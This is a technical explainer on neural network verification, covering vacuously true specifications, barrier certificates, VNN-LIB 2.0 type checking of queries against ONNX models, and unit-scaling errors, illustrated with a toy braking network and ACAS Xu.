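Demanding robustness everywhere is unreasonable, because a network that distinguishes two classes has to switch from one to the other somewhere, and near that boundary a small change will alter the answer. Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the properties that have to hold for all inputs, allows for this by accepting non-robust behaviour close to the boundary. The requirement becomes

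for all x and x′, if x′ is within ε of x and the network is confident at x, then it gives the same answer at x′.

The condition includes "the network is confident at x", which depends on the network's output. A network that is never confident therefore satisfies the property even if it is not robust anywhere.

A confidence threshold for the braking network can be too high for any input to reach. If confidence is measured as the margin between the network's two scores, and both inputs range from 0 to 1, "continue" wins by at most 1.5, when the distance is 1, whatever the speed. "Brake" wins by at most 0.5, when the distance is 0 and the speed is 1. The margin therefore never exceeds 1.5, so any property that applies only to margins above 2 holds vacuously. Both "whenever the margin exceeds 2, the vehicle brakes" and "whenever the margin exceeds 2, the vehicle continues" hold.

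The number 2 in the specification looks reasonable, and converting scores to probabilities doesn't make the problem easier to spot. Softmax, the usual conversion, turns a margin of 1.5 between two scores into a probability of about 82%. An engineer might sensibly require robustness wherever the network assigns a probability of at least 90%, but this network never reaches that threshold, so the requirement would apply to no input.

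A condition can also be empty for one answer but not for the other. With a threshold of 0.6, many inputs qualify, such as (0.5, 0), where "continue" wins by 1. But "brake" never wins by more than 0.5, so the vehicle brakes on none of the qualifying inputs. The engineer would learn nothing about the stability of braking decisions from a result of "holds" for the whole property. For properties of this kind, it makes sense to look for a qualifying input for each answer the network can give.

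### Sets that a learned function defines

Control engineers sometimes train a second function to certify the behaviour of a first. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number, rather like its energy, that should fall as the system approaches a target state. If the number falls at every state where it is at or below some level, the system reaches its target from any of those states. A barrier function marks out a set of safe states that the system should never leave. Neural networks can serve as either kind of function, and verifiers already check them. Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of α,β-CROWN used a new technique to cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by over half.

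In both cases the learned function defines the set on which it must meet the main condition. If that set is empty, the condition holds.

One example is a barrier function for the braking vehicle, h = x0 − x1 − b, where b is a positive number learned in training. A state counts as safe if h is at least 0. The certificate has two conditions: h must be negative in every collision state, where the distance x0 is 0, and from every safe state, the vehicle's next state must also be safe. The example assumes that "continue" keeps the speed constant.

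The first condition holds for any positive b. With b = 0.5, the safe set is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), covering one eighth of all states. At (1, 0.5) the network chooses "continue", the distance shrinks and h drops below 0, so the second condition fails. It fails in the same way for any b below 1, at the state with distance 1 and speed 1 − b. With b = 1, the safe set contains only one state, a vehicle at distance 1 that is stationary and remains so, and both conditions hold. With b = 2, h is never above −1, so no state is safe and both conditions hold again. The certificate is therefore valid only when b is at least 1, but it is then not useful because the safe set contains at most one state.

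At b = 1 the set is not empty, so a test for emptiness would accept it. The same problem can arise with Lyapunov functions. They are normally required to be 0 at the target, so the set contains at least that state, but it may contain no others. Verifiers often exclude a small neighbourhood of the target because the decrease there is too small to prove numerically, and this may leave no states to check.

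The remedy is to require the safe set to have a certain size. The usual definition of a barrier certificate does this by including a set of starting states, all of which must be safe. If the braking vehicle can start anywhere with a distance from 0.8 to 1 and a speed from 0 to 0.1, then b can be at most 0.7 and the certificate fails, which is the correct result for this network. If there is no natural set of starting states, an engineer can require the safe set to contain some fixed box, which is another "for all" question that a verifier can answer. Estimating the set's volume from random states is easier but proves less.

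Methods for finding input regions must also rule out the trivial answer of an empty region. *LEVIS* (2024), for example, looks for the largest region on which a network's outputs meet a requirement. If any such region were acceptable, an empty one would do. *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* generates box-shaped input conditions and aims to make them "as weak as possible", meaning that they admit as many inputs as possible.

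### Training towards an empty condition

If P is a fixed box, training cannot change it, so a network can satisfy the property only through its outputs for inputs in that box. If P depends on something that training controls, the network can also satisfy the property by making P false.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe methods that translate a logical property into a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. One way to translate "if A then B" is to measure how far A is true and how far B is false, then multiply the two. The loss is 0 if either factor is 0. Suppose robustness is required wherever the margin exceeds 1, and at some input the margin is 1.5 while the robustness requirement fails by 0.2. The loss is 0.5 times 0.2, or 0.1. Training can reduce it by making the network more robust at that input, which may involve changing many weights and make things worse at other inputs, or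 by reducing the margin. Halving both of the braking network's scores leaves every decision unchanged and reduces the largest margin to 0.75, so the loss becomes 0 at every input.

Ordinary training works against this collapse, because the standard loss for classifiers keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers. Whether confidence collapses therefore depends on how heavily the training weighs each loss. Training a certificate may involve no such opposing loss. For the barrier function above, a loss built only from the two conditions would push b upwards until it reached 1, and would then be satisfied. The loss rewards this outcome, but that doesn't establish how often trained models reach it. An empty condition after this kind of training would still be unsurprising. The size requirement belongs in the training as well as in the final check, for example as a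 share of the test images on which the network must exceed the confidence threshold.

### Finding an input in scope

For a box, the check takes one comparison per input, to confirm that the lower bound is at most the upper bound. The two bounds may be equal, and an example query in Roy and colleagues' paper fixes every input at exactly 0. A computer can check all 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image in a fraction of a second. Dividing 0 by 0 during data preparation gives NaN ("not a number"), and every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A program will therefore miss a NaN bound if it raises an error when the lower bound is greater than the upper bound, but will catch it if it raises an error unless the lower bound is at most the upper bound.

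If P consists of several boxes, as it does when it comes from a dataset of images, each box needs its own check. One non-empty box makes P non-empty, so a check of P as a whole could miss 99 empty boxes.

If P contains constraints on several inputs at once, and all of them are linear, the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A linear program normally looks for the point in such a region that maximizes some quantity. When that quantity is constant, the program only checks whether the region contains any point, as Isac notes in slides on neural network verification. Linear programs with thousands of variables are routine, so this check takes little computation compared with verification.

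The answer is more informative if the program maximises a number t such that every constraint holds by a margin of at least t. For the braking box, the largest t is 0.1, at the middle of the box. With x0 ≥ x1 added, it is −0.2, meaning that every constraint would have to be loosened by 0.2 before any input satisfied them all. Solvers accept tiny violations because of rounding, so a region that is only just empty can appear to contain a point. Requiring t to be clearly above 0 avoids this, but it also rejects regions that are deliberately flat, such as a box with one input fixed.

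Linear programs work with real numbers, so they can return values that an input isn't allowed to take. For example, no whole number is strictly between 0 and 1, but a linear program can return 0.5 for an input declared as a whole number. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with yes/no inputs, which specifications usually encode as any number from 0 to 1 because listing the two permitted values slows verification. If a query restricts such an input to the range from 0.2 to 0.8, no meaningful input satisfies it, but the linear program still finds one. Any input the check returns should therefore also be tested against the declared types and permitted values.

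When P mentions the outputs, the check has to involve the network. An example query in Isac's slides has x1 between 2 and 3, x2 between −1 and 1, and an output y between 0.25 and 0.5, where y is ReLU(−2 · ReLU(x1 − x2)). The input bounds can be satisfied, but x1 − x2 is at least 1 within them, so the outer ReLU receives at most −2 and y is always 0. If the range for y were a condition of the property, no input within the bounds would satisfy it, and checking the bounds alone would not reveal this.

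Saelzer and Lange (2021) study whether a network produces an output of a given kind for some permitted input. This problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case. They show that it is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and simple specifications. So in the worst case, checking that some input satisfies a confidence condition can be as hard as the verification it is supposed to precede.

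Typical cases are easier. The check needs only one input that satisfies the condition, and random sampling, or repeatedly adjusting an input to increase the network's confidence, will often find one in seconds. If the search finds nothing, interval propagation may prove that no such input exists. For the braking network, a single pass bounds y0 − y1 between −1.5 and 0.5 over the whole range of inputs, which rules out a margin above 2. A complete solver is needed only when both attempts fail, and if it runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the property applied to any input.

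In Vehicle, an engineer can require in one specification that some input satisfies P and that every such input satisfies Q. According to its documentation, Vehicle handles "for all" properties, "exists" properties, and a property that joins one of each with "and", because it can verify the two parts separately. For the "exists" part, it returns the input it finds as a witness. It can't handle one kind of quantifier nested inside the other, and its variables may appear only in linear expressions, which rules out, for instance, a condition on the square of a distance.

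Anyone can check whether an input returned by the solver meets the conditions, but accepting a report that no such input exists requires trusting the solver. In August 2023, Daggitt reported on Marabou's GitHub issues page that Marabou had returned "unsat" for a query with constant inputs and no output constraints. The constant inputs themselves should satisfy such a query. An engineer using Marabou to test whether a single-point region was empty could have received a false alarm, which wastes time but doesn't let a faulty specification through.

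### What a single input can settle

One valid witness proves that some input satisfies P, but it gives little information about the rest of the region. For example, the box with 0.95 typed as the lowest speed contains many witnesses but misses the whole triangle where the vehicle drives on. Similarly, a dataset that loads only one of its 10,000 rows still passes a check that it is not empty.

A solver can return any input from the region in the file, so an input that a person picks from the written requirement is a better test. For the braking property, someone could check that P admits (0.2, 0.8), the farthest obstacle and the lowest speed that the requirement covers. Both the swapped bounds and the 0.95 would fail this test. A second input that should be out of scope, such as (0.5, 0.9), can show that the region is too large. For a dataset, someone can compare the number of rows with the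 expected number. These tests take almost no computing time, but somebody has to work out the expected answers from the requirement.

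## Matching the specification to the model's inputs and outputs

A query can admit exactly the inputs its author intended and still not fit the network. The query and the network are separate files, often from different people. If somebody retrains the braking network with a third action, or an export script drops an output, the query file doesn't change. Whether anyone notices the mismatch depends on how much the query format lets its author state about the model, and on what the tool does when the two files don't match.

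### What version 1.0 left open

The first version of VNN-LIB used variable names such as X_0 and Y_0 to link a query to the network's input and output tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape, such as 1 row by 2 columns. Roy and colleagues point out that a query contained only assertions about these variables. It had no place to state how many inputs the author expected, how the network arranged them or what kind of numbers they were.

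Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools came to accept subtly different syntax. Because there was no definition to compare against, the documentation of *vnnlib*, a Python package that reads these files, describes the package's coverage as a superset of what an example parser for VNN-COMP supported. Descriptions of what version 1.0 could express also conflict. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it lacked, while Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0.

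Users also couldn't specify which numeric type the solver should reason about, and there was no rule for translating a query file into a precise mathematical problem. Without such a rule, nobody can prove that a solver answers the question in the file, or that a program that rewrites queries preserves their meaning.

Some benchmarks work around the format by changing the network. In LinearizeNN, one of the competition's benchmarks, the property compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input. The benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the output side, followed by an extra linear layer. In ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, the constraints involve sines and cosines, which the format doesn't support, so the constraint calculations are built into the network. These are reasonable solutions, but a Y variable in such a query no longer stands for something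 the original controller or predictor outputs, so checking the query against the original network's documentation would mean comparing the wrong things.

### What a tool might do with a mismatch

Suppose the earlier export error has left the braking network with only its "brake" output. The query still includes the condition Y_0 ≤ Y_1, but the network has no Y_1. A tool could stop with an error, treat Y_1 as a free variable, skip the assertion, or read a 0 from an empty slot in memory. Several responses are also possible if the author forgets the two lines that bound x0. Version 1.0 rules out none of these responses. The table works through them as possibilities, not as the known behaviour of particular tools.

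| Fault | Response | Question the solver then answers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network has no Y_1 | Stop | none | error |
| Network has no Y_1 | Let Y_1 take any value | Can some number be at least as large as the brake score? | violated |
| Network has no Y_1 | Skip the assertion | Is there any input in the box? | violated |
| Network has no Y_1 | Read Y_1 as 0 | Is the brake score ever 0 or less in the box? | holds |
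| Query has no bounds on x0 | Let x0 take any value | Does the vehicle ever drive on at high speed, at any distance? | violated |
| Query has no bounds on x0 | Set x0 to 0 | Does it drive on at high speed when the distance is exactly 0? | holds |

Both "holds" verdicts are false assurances. The brake score is at least 0.6 throughout the box, so it is never 0 or less. At distance 0 and a speed of 0.8 or more, "brake" scores at least 0.8 and "continue" scores 0.5. Neither result rules out the failure at (0.2, 0.8), where the vehicle still drives on.

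Freeing a variable or skipping an assertion gives the solver more candidates to search, so it can only make a counterexample easier to find, though that counterexample may be a false alarm. Fixing a variable at some value removes candidates and can remove all the real counterexamples.

Skipping is not always on the safe side, though, because a query can contain "or". Suppose the retrained network has a third output, y2, for "swerve", and the property requires "brake" to beat both alternatives. The query is then

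y0 ≤ y1 or y0 ≤ y2.

If someone types Y_3 for Y_2 and the tool skips the alternative it can't interpret, only y0 ≤ y1 remains. For speeds of 0.95 and above, "brake" always scores higher than "continue", so the tool reports "holds" for that box even if "swerve" scores 5 everywhere. Robustness queries for classifiers also list alternatives in this way, since they check whether any other class can win. With 100 classes, a skipped alternative would be hard to spot.

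A query that omits one of the model's outputs can give a misleading result even when the verifier works correctly. If nobody updates the old query after the retraining, it still checks only whether y0 ≤ y1, with no explicit assumption that "brake" and "continue" are the only two actions. A sound verifier then correctly reports "holds" for speeds from 0.95, even though the vehicle swerves.

Numbering can also cause errors when a tensor has several dimensions. Names such as X_1000 refer to positions in a single list of all the values in a 224 by 224 colour image. If the list gives all the red values first, row by row, X_1000 is the red value in row 4, column 104, counting from 0. If it goes pixel by pixel, with three colour values for each, X_1000 is the green value in row 1, column 109. A query written in one order and read in the other still has the right number of variables, so counting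 them doesn't reveal the error. But the region it describes surrounds a scrambled picture, where the network's stability doesn't matter.

### Network theories

Matthew Daggitt, who maintains the standard with colleagues, asked for comments on a second version in July 2025 on *vnn-list*, the field's mailing list, and the new version came out that December. One obstacle specific to this format was that a query's meaning depends on the ONNX file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write formal semantics for part of ONNX, but Roy and colleagues note that it had announced no release date as of 2026. ONNX also keeps changing, so a standard tied to one release would soon be out of date.

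Their solution is a network theory, which lists the minimum a model format must supply before queries about its models make sense. It begins with notation. The format must have a set of numeric types (ONNX has float32, float64, int32 and others), ways to write tensors and models, a way to refer to the output of any node in a network, and a function that lists a model's final outputs.

The format must also define judgements about types, which determine whether a numeral such as 1.1 belongs to a given numeric type, whether a tensor has a given type and shape, what inputs and outputs a model has, and whether a named node output exists. Another judgement determines whether two models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure but possibly different weights.

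The meanings come last, and they cover which set of values each numeric type represents, which function a model computes for each output, and how comparison and arithmetic work on the model's numbers.

VNN-LIB 2.0 refers to these items but does not define them. In practice, each version of ONNX's operator set supplies its own definitions, and the solver reads the version number from the model file. If a query involves several model files with different versions, the solver should stop with an error. The same query file can mean different things when models are exported differently. Roy and colleagues therefore want every verification record to give both the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes leave out.

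A network theory does not define what each ONNX operator computes, and its last part remains incomplete until someone does. Checking whether a query fits a model requires much less, because an ONNX file already lists the types and shapes of the model's inputs and outputs. The theory must still settle some details, such as how to treat a dimension that has a name instead of a number. ONNX allows this, often for the batch size, and the theory must specify whether such a dimension matches a declared size of 1.

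### The braking query in version 2.0

After a line that gives the version of the standard, the braking query looks like this:

```
(declare-network braking
  (declare-input X float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 0.2))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

The five assertions are the same as before. The new declaration above them records the author's belief that the network has one input tensor and one output tensor, each with 1 row and 2 columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. It doesn't name an ONNX file or describe the layers between input and output. The user links the name "braking" to a file when starting the solver.

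Indices start at 0 and give a position in each dimension, so X[0,1] is row 0, column 1. This replaces the long list of numbered variables, so the specification writer no longer has to decide how to flatten an image.

The assertions are then checked against type rules before anyone opens the model file. Each row of the table shows one change to the braking query that breaks a rule.

| Change to the query | Reason for rejection |
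|---|---|
| `Z[0,1]` in place of `Y[0,1]` | No declaration introduces Z |
| `Y[0,0,1]` in place of `Y[0,1]` | Three indices for a tensor with two dimensions |
| `Y[0,2]` in place of `Y[0,1]` | The columns are numbered 0 and 1 |
| Y declared as float64, with an added line `(<= Y[0,0] X[0,1])` | The two sides have different numeric types |
| X declared as int32 | 0.2 is not a whole number |
| An added line `(<= 1.0 0.0)` | No variable gives the comparison a type |

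An author who counts from 1 would write Y[0,1] ≤ Y[0,2] in the last assertion. The third rule catches this mistake only because index 2 is past the end of the tensor. ACAS Xu has five outputs, so an author who wrote positions 1 and 2 to mean the first two outputs would refer to the second and third instead, and none of the rules would catch the error.

The standard's rule on numeric types does not currently allow even the lossless conversion from float16 to float32 within a comparison. This rejects some harmless queries, but it means tools do not have to infer which conversion the query's author intended.

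### Fitting the model to the declaration

The solver receives the query and a mapping from each declared network name to a model file. Roy and colleagues call a model well-typed for its declaration if its inputs and outputs have the declared types and shapes, any inner node the query mentions exists and has the declared type, and any stated relation to another network is true.

The faulty export with one output fails the first condition because its output has 1 column and the declaration requires 2. The retrained network with the "swerve" output also fails it, with 3 columns. Version 1.0 let this mismatch through without any tool being at fault. A copy of the network exported with 64-bit numbers also fails, although its scores would be almost the same.

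The tool has to find inner nodes, which the standard calls hidden nodes, by name. If an engineer constrains the value that enters the braking network's first ReLU and a later export renames that node, the tool can't find it and has to reject the model. The tool would constrain a different node without warning only if the new file reused the old name for a node with the same type and shape.

The formal meaning of a query depends on these checks. Roy and colleagues define it as a function that takes a set of models that are well-typed for the query and returns true (SAT) if some assignment of input tensors makes every assertion true at once. The one-output file is not a permitted argument, so the function has no value there, just as division has no value when the divisor is 0. The fit between the files is therefore a precondition for evaluating the query, not an assumption or an obligation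 within it. Both "holds" and "violated" would be wrong results, and a tool that follows the standard can only report an error.

This settles what tools should do, but their code may do something else. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs, and released it as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). That work checks that the standard is consistent with itself. Tool developers can use a C++ library that reads queries and checks types. Daggitt outlined three steps for upgrading an existing solver: adding a library, updating the code that goes through the property, and supporting the new command-line format. A developer who worked only from this outline might leave out the comparison with the model, because a program can apply every rule in the table above by reading only the query file.

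### Queries about two networks

Some properties compare two runs of a network. For example, an engineer might require that the brake score never falls when the speed rises and the distance stays the same. The counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the query needs the network twice:

```
(declare-network braking
  (declare-input A float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output B float32 [1,2]))
(declare-network braking_again
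  (equal-to braking)
  (declare-input C float32 [1,2])
  (declare-output D float32 [1,2]))

(assert (== A[0,0] C[0,0]))
(assert (<= A[0,1] C[0,1]))
(assert (< D[0,0] B[0,0]))
```

When all inputs are between 0 and 1, this query is unsatisfiable for the braking network because ReLU(x1 − x0) never falls as x1 rises. Version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users first had to merge two copies into a single ONNX file.

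The equal-to line requires both names to refer to the same model file, not just to files that compute the same function. Suppose someone supplies two different files by mistake. The network under test has the brake score ReLU(1 − x1), so it brakes less the faster it goes. The second file is the always-braking network from earlier, with the score ReLU(x0 + x1 + 1). The first score is at most 1 and the second is at least 1, so D[0,0] is never below B[0,0]. Without the equal-to line, the solver reports "holds" even though the network under test has the fault being checked for. The shapes all match, so only the equal-to line rejects the pair.

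A weaker condition, isomorphic-to, is for comparing versions of a network, such as before and after retraining. It requires the same structure and the same input and output shapes, so it would reject a retrained version with an extra layer, but it allows different weights and numeric types. If both files in the mistaken pair above consist of one linear layer and a ReLU, and the author writes isomorphic-to instead of equal-to, the check would miss the mistake.

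Both conditions also speed up solvers, because specifying that two networks are related lets a solver reuse results about one for the other. This makes checking the files more important, since a tool that relied on the equal-to line for speed without comparing the files could apply the always-braking network's bounds to a network that doesn't brake.

### What the type rules let through

A well-typed query can still be empty. Swapped bounds pass the type check, as the previous section explained. So does 1 ≤ X[0,0] − X[0,0], which is effectively a comparison between constants. It has a type because it contains a variable, but it simplifies to 1 ≤ 0, which no input can satisfy. A separate check is therefore still needed to find an input in scope.

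A less visible fault comes from the way the standard matches inputs. When a network has several input tensors, the first declaration goes with the first input in the ONNX file, the second with the second, and so on. Names play no part. Suppose an engineer exports the braking network with separate tensors, in the order distance, speed for the inputs and brake, continue for the outputs. The author of the query lists them the other way round:

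```
(declare-network braking
  (declare-input speed float32 [1,1])
  (declare-input distance float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output continue float32 [1,1])
  (declare-output brake float32 [1,1]))

(assert (>= distance[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= distance[0,0] 0.2))
(assert (>= speed[0,0] 0.8))
(assert (<= speed[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (<= brake[0,0] continue[0,0]))
```

In this file, "speed" now refers to the network's distance input and "distance" to its speed input, so the box covers distances from 0.8 to 1 and speeds from 0 to 0.2. The output names are also swapped, so the last line requires the "continue" score to be no higher than the "brake" score. A reviewer would find nothing wrong, because every tensor has the same type and shape and the query and the model are therefore well-typed. For a slow vehicle far from any obstacle, "brake" scores 0 and "continue" scores at least 1.3, so the solver returns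 UNSAT. This proves that the vehicle continues in these conditions, but the result is recorded as proof that it brakes when the obstacle is near and the speed is high.

If the author had reversed only the inputs, the answer would have been "violated", with a counterexample such as a distance of 0.1 and a speed of 0.9. Anyone who tried those values in the vehicle's own software would see the vehicle brake and would then look for the mistake. With both lists reversed, there is no counterexample to try.

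Roy and colleagues deliberately chose to ignore names. They argue that a query should constrain the function a network computes, not the details of its file, and that names often change when someone re-exports a model or updates a tool. Requiring names to match would needlessly break working queries. This is a fair argument against treating a mismatch as an error, but a weaker one against issuing a warning. A tool could print the pairs it has formed, and a line that pairs "speed" with an input called "distance" would alert almost anyone. Where the file's names are uninformative, checking one known result can also reveal a mismatch. A distance of 0.2 and a speed of 0.8 should give "brake" 0.6 and "continue" 0.7, but under the crossed declaration they give 1.3 and 0.

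The same confusion can occur inside one tensor. The type of X does not indicate that column 0 is the distance. If an author consistently swaps rows and columns when indexing a square image, every index still fits the shape.

Queries with the type "real" get less checking. The model only has to match the declared shapes, and its own numeric types don't matter. A version of the braking network that accepts only whole numbers would therefore pass this check. The only whole-number input in the box is a distance of 0 and a speed of 1, where the vehicle brakes. The solver could still raise a false alarm by returning (0.2, 0.8) as a counterexample, which the network can't accept as input.

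### Vehicle and CAISAR

When engineers write specifications in Vehicle or CAISAR, a program generates the queries, so the fit between specification and model matters at two levels.

Vehicle makes a tensor's size part of its type. A specification for the braking network would declare the network as a function from two real numbers to two real numbers, and the type checker would reject any mention of a third output before Vehicle called a solver. Because the sizes are in the declaration and not in the property, a wrong size can't be a false premise that makes the property vacuously true. But the declaration is only the author's belief about the network. A person or program still has to compare it with the ONNX file, because type checking the specification doesn't.

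CAISAR's published examples put the length inside the property. For ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, they have this form:

for all inputs, if "has_length input 5", then if the input is within its bounds, the output condition holds.

A specification can include the input's length as an assumption. Suppose someone copies a specification written for a network with five inputs, uses it for a network with four, and forgets to change the length from 5 to 4. If "all inputs" means every input this network accepts, none has length 5, so the property holds vacuously.

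A program that interprets the specification need not read it so literally. The stated length is an obvious source for the number of input variables the query needs. The program might compare 5 with the model's 4 and stop, which would be the right response. Or it might create five variables and pass the solver a query with one too many, so that the outcome depends on the solver. The notation alone does not determine which happens. An engineer who uses CAISAR can find out for a particular release by changing the 5 to a 4 in the ACAS Xu example and running it. Only an error is acceptable, and a result of "holds" would mean that every length in the team's specifications needs checking by hand.

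Translation can also hide a mismatch from later checks. According to *[ANN] CAISAR release 2.0, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness*, CAISAR can now verify properties of several networks by generating a new ONNX file that reproduces their behaviour and contains parts of the specification, which avoids the limit of one network per query. But when one program writes both the model file and the query, they will normally match even if the engineer paired the original networks with the wrong specification. Type checking in VNN-LIB 2.0 can't detect that mistake, so the translator has to check the original files before combining them.

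### Adoption by late 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 was the first competition to use version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 benchmarks in the regular track came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. The extended track had six benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track, and four of these came only in version 2.0. Tools handled most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't recognise. Results from the regular track therefore don't show which version a tool used.

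The extended track is more informative. Only two of its six benchmarks had a version 1.0 file, and the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so a tool that couldn't read version 2.0 could score at most 200 points.

| Tool | Extended-track score | What the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 600.0 | Best or joint best on all four benchmarks that were only in 2.0 |
| Vibecheck | 574.0 | Points on all four |
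| PyRAT | 478.0 | Points on at least three |
| NNV | 271.3 | Points on at least one |
| n2v | 178.0 | Undetermined |
| CORA | 158.0 | Undetermined from the score alone |

CORA's developers listed the benchmarks they entered, which included two that existed only in version 2.0 and neither of the two available in both versions, so its points evidently came from the new format. With CORA, at least five of the thirteen tools in the competition scored points using version 2.0. Among the tools that were further behind, SobolBox accepted version 1.0 specifications, and Agate read version 2.0 with its own parser, which didn't support strict inequalities such as "<". The organisers aim to move entirely to version 2.0 in 2027.

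Partial support is less dangerous now that a solver can declare it. The standard includes a "supports" command that makes a solver list its capabilities. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered solver, runs this command and records the answer, so that users can search for a tool that handles, say, polynomial arithmetic. These records are self-reported and don't show whether a solver rejects a model that doesn't fit its query.

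Falling back to version 1.0 needs some care for the same reason. Trying the older file is sensible when a solver can't handle a construct. But if the type rules have rejected the query or the model, falling back ignores that rejection and passes the one-output braking network to a parser that may read the missing score as 0. A script that falls back after any failure will do this even if nobody intended it.

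No category in the competition rewards a tool for correctly rejecting a query that doesn't match the network, and a runtime error scores 0 points, the same as a timeout. A benchmark that tests for this would be easy to build. It could pair the braking query with the one-output network, the "swerve" network and a 64-bit export, and count an error as the only correct result.

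## Inputs of the right shape with the wrong meaning

Typing rules compare shapes and numeric types, but the numbers in a query carry no units. A query can therefore supply a distance in kilometres, or even a speed, where the network takes a distance in metres, and still pass the type check. If the person writing the query and the person who built the network interpret the numbers differently, the verifier can return a correct answer about situations that nobody meant to ask about.

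### A requirement in the wrong units

The braking network takes inputs from 0 to 1. Suppose these represent distances up to 100 m and speeds up to 50 m/s, and the vehicle's software divides the distance by 100 and the speed by 50 before each call. Engineers use this rescaling, called normalisation, because networks learn better from inputs of similar size. The braking box then comes from the requirement that the vehicle brake when it is within 20 m of an obstacle and travelling at 40 to 50 m/s.

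An engineer who doesn't know about the scaling might enter this requirement in kilometres and kilometres per hour. The query would have x0 in [0, 0.02] and x1 in [144, 180]. The bounds are in the right order, the box is non-empty, and the shapes match. Within the box, "brake" scores at least 144 − 0.02 = 143.98 and "continue" scores at most 0.52, so y0 − y1 is at least 143.46. Even plain interval propagation proves the property, although the vehicle still fails to brake at 20 m and 40 m/s.

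Strictly, this is a wrong specification, not a vacuous pass. Many inputs satisfy P, and the verdict depends on the network, since a network that never scored "brake" above 0.5 would fail. But the whole box lies outside the range from 0 to 1, so the proof covers only inputs the vehicle's software never sends.

### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, split a program that uses a network into parts, which makes it possible to say exactly where this mistake lies. An embedding e turns measured quantities into the vector that the network f receives. An un-embedding u turns the network's output into something the rest of the program, s, can use. For the braking vehicle:

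- e(d, v) = (d/100, v/50), with d in metres and v in metres per second
- f is the braking network
- u picks the action with the higher score
- s is the rest of the vehicle's software, together with a model of how the vehicle moves

The controller as a whole is u∘f∘e, meaning e first, then f, then u. A safety argument needs a property at each of three levels. The network property Ξ concerns scaled vectors, the solution property Φ concerns metres and actions, and the system property Ψ might be that the vehicle never hits an obstacle. Three lemmas connect them:

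1. Ξ(f)
2. for every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u∘g∘e)
3. for every controller h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))

Taking f for g and u∘f∘e for h gives Ψ(s(u∘f∘e)), which is the result that people outside the verification team care about.

A network verifier proves only the first lemma. For the correct box, the second can be proved in one line of arithmetic, because a distance from 0 to 20 m becomes a number from 0 to 0.2. For the box in kilometres, the first lemma is true but the second is false. The braking network is a counterexample to the second, since it satisfies Ξ on that box but outputs "continue" at 20 m and 40 m/s.

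Daggitt and colleagues use the term embedding gap for the lack of a practical way to prove the second lemma. Network verifiers can't handle the discrete quantities and arbitrary computations that e and u may contain. Interactive theorem provers, in which a person builds a proof and the computer checks each step, can handle them, but the person would have to write out Ξ by hand over what may be tens of thousands of scaled inputs. In practice, teams write the specification three times, for training, verification and the system proof, and judge informally that the versions agree.

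### Two ways to use the valid range

Let V be the set of inputs that the network's designers meant it to receive, which for the braking network is the square where both inputs are between 0 and 1. It seems natural to add V to the specification as an assumption:

for all x, V(x) and P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

With the box in kilometres, the engineer's added statement about the network, though true, turns a wrong specification into a vacuous one. No number is both at most 1 and at least 144, so no input is in scope and the answer is "holds" again, whatever the network computes.

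The alternative is to make the valid range a requirement on P:

for all x, P(x) implies V(x).

The check fails at (0.01, 150), for example, and a tool can report that the query contains a speed of 150 when the maximum is 1. For boxes, the check only compares the ends of each range and doesn't involve the network.

In the assumption version, searching for an input in scope would also expose the fault, but only because the box lies completely out of range. Suppose instead that a faulty conversion gives speeds from 0.95 to 1.2 and leaves the distances correct. The assumption trims the box to speeds from 0.95 to 1, where the property holds and the search would find many witnesses, so only the containment check fails.

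Containment can't detect a wrong number that is within the valid range. If the engineer scales the speed correctly but leaves the distance in kilometres, x0 is in [0, 0.02] and x1 is in [0.8, 1]. The box is well inside the valid range, y0 − y1 is at least 0.26, and the verifier reports "holds". The proof covers only obstacles within 2 m instead of the required 20 m. To find the error, someone has to convert the box's distance bounds back into metres and compare them with the requirement.

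### ACAS Xu in feet and in network units

The published ACAS Xu networks come with their scaling constants. A copy of one network file, hosted by auro.re, lists them in its header, along with the range for each input.

| Input | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (ft) | 0 | 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 |
| Angle to intruder (rad) | −π | π | 0 | 2π |
| Intruder's heading (rad) | −π | π | 0 | 2π |
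| Own speed (ft/s) | 100 | 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | 0 | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 |

The network receives each input value minus its mean, divided by its divisor. Its output scores have a mean of 7.51888 and a divisor of 373.94992. The *acas xu* page of CAISAR's manual states property 1, which concerns a distant, slow intruder, in the original units. These means and divisors are enough to convert it.

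| Original condition | Calculation | Condition for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ≥ 55,947.691 | (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 | first input ≥ 0.6 |
| Own speed ≥ 1,145 | (1,145 − 650) / 1,100 | fourth input ≥ 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed ≤ 60 | (60 − 600) / 1,200 | fifth input ≤ −0.45 |
| "Clear of conflict" score ≤ 1,500 | (1,500 − 7.51888) / 373.94992 | first output ≤ 3.9911 |

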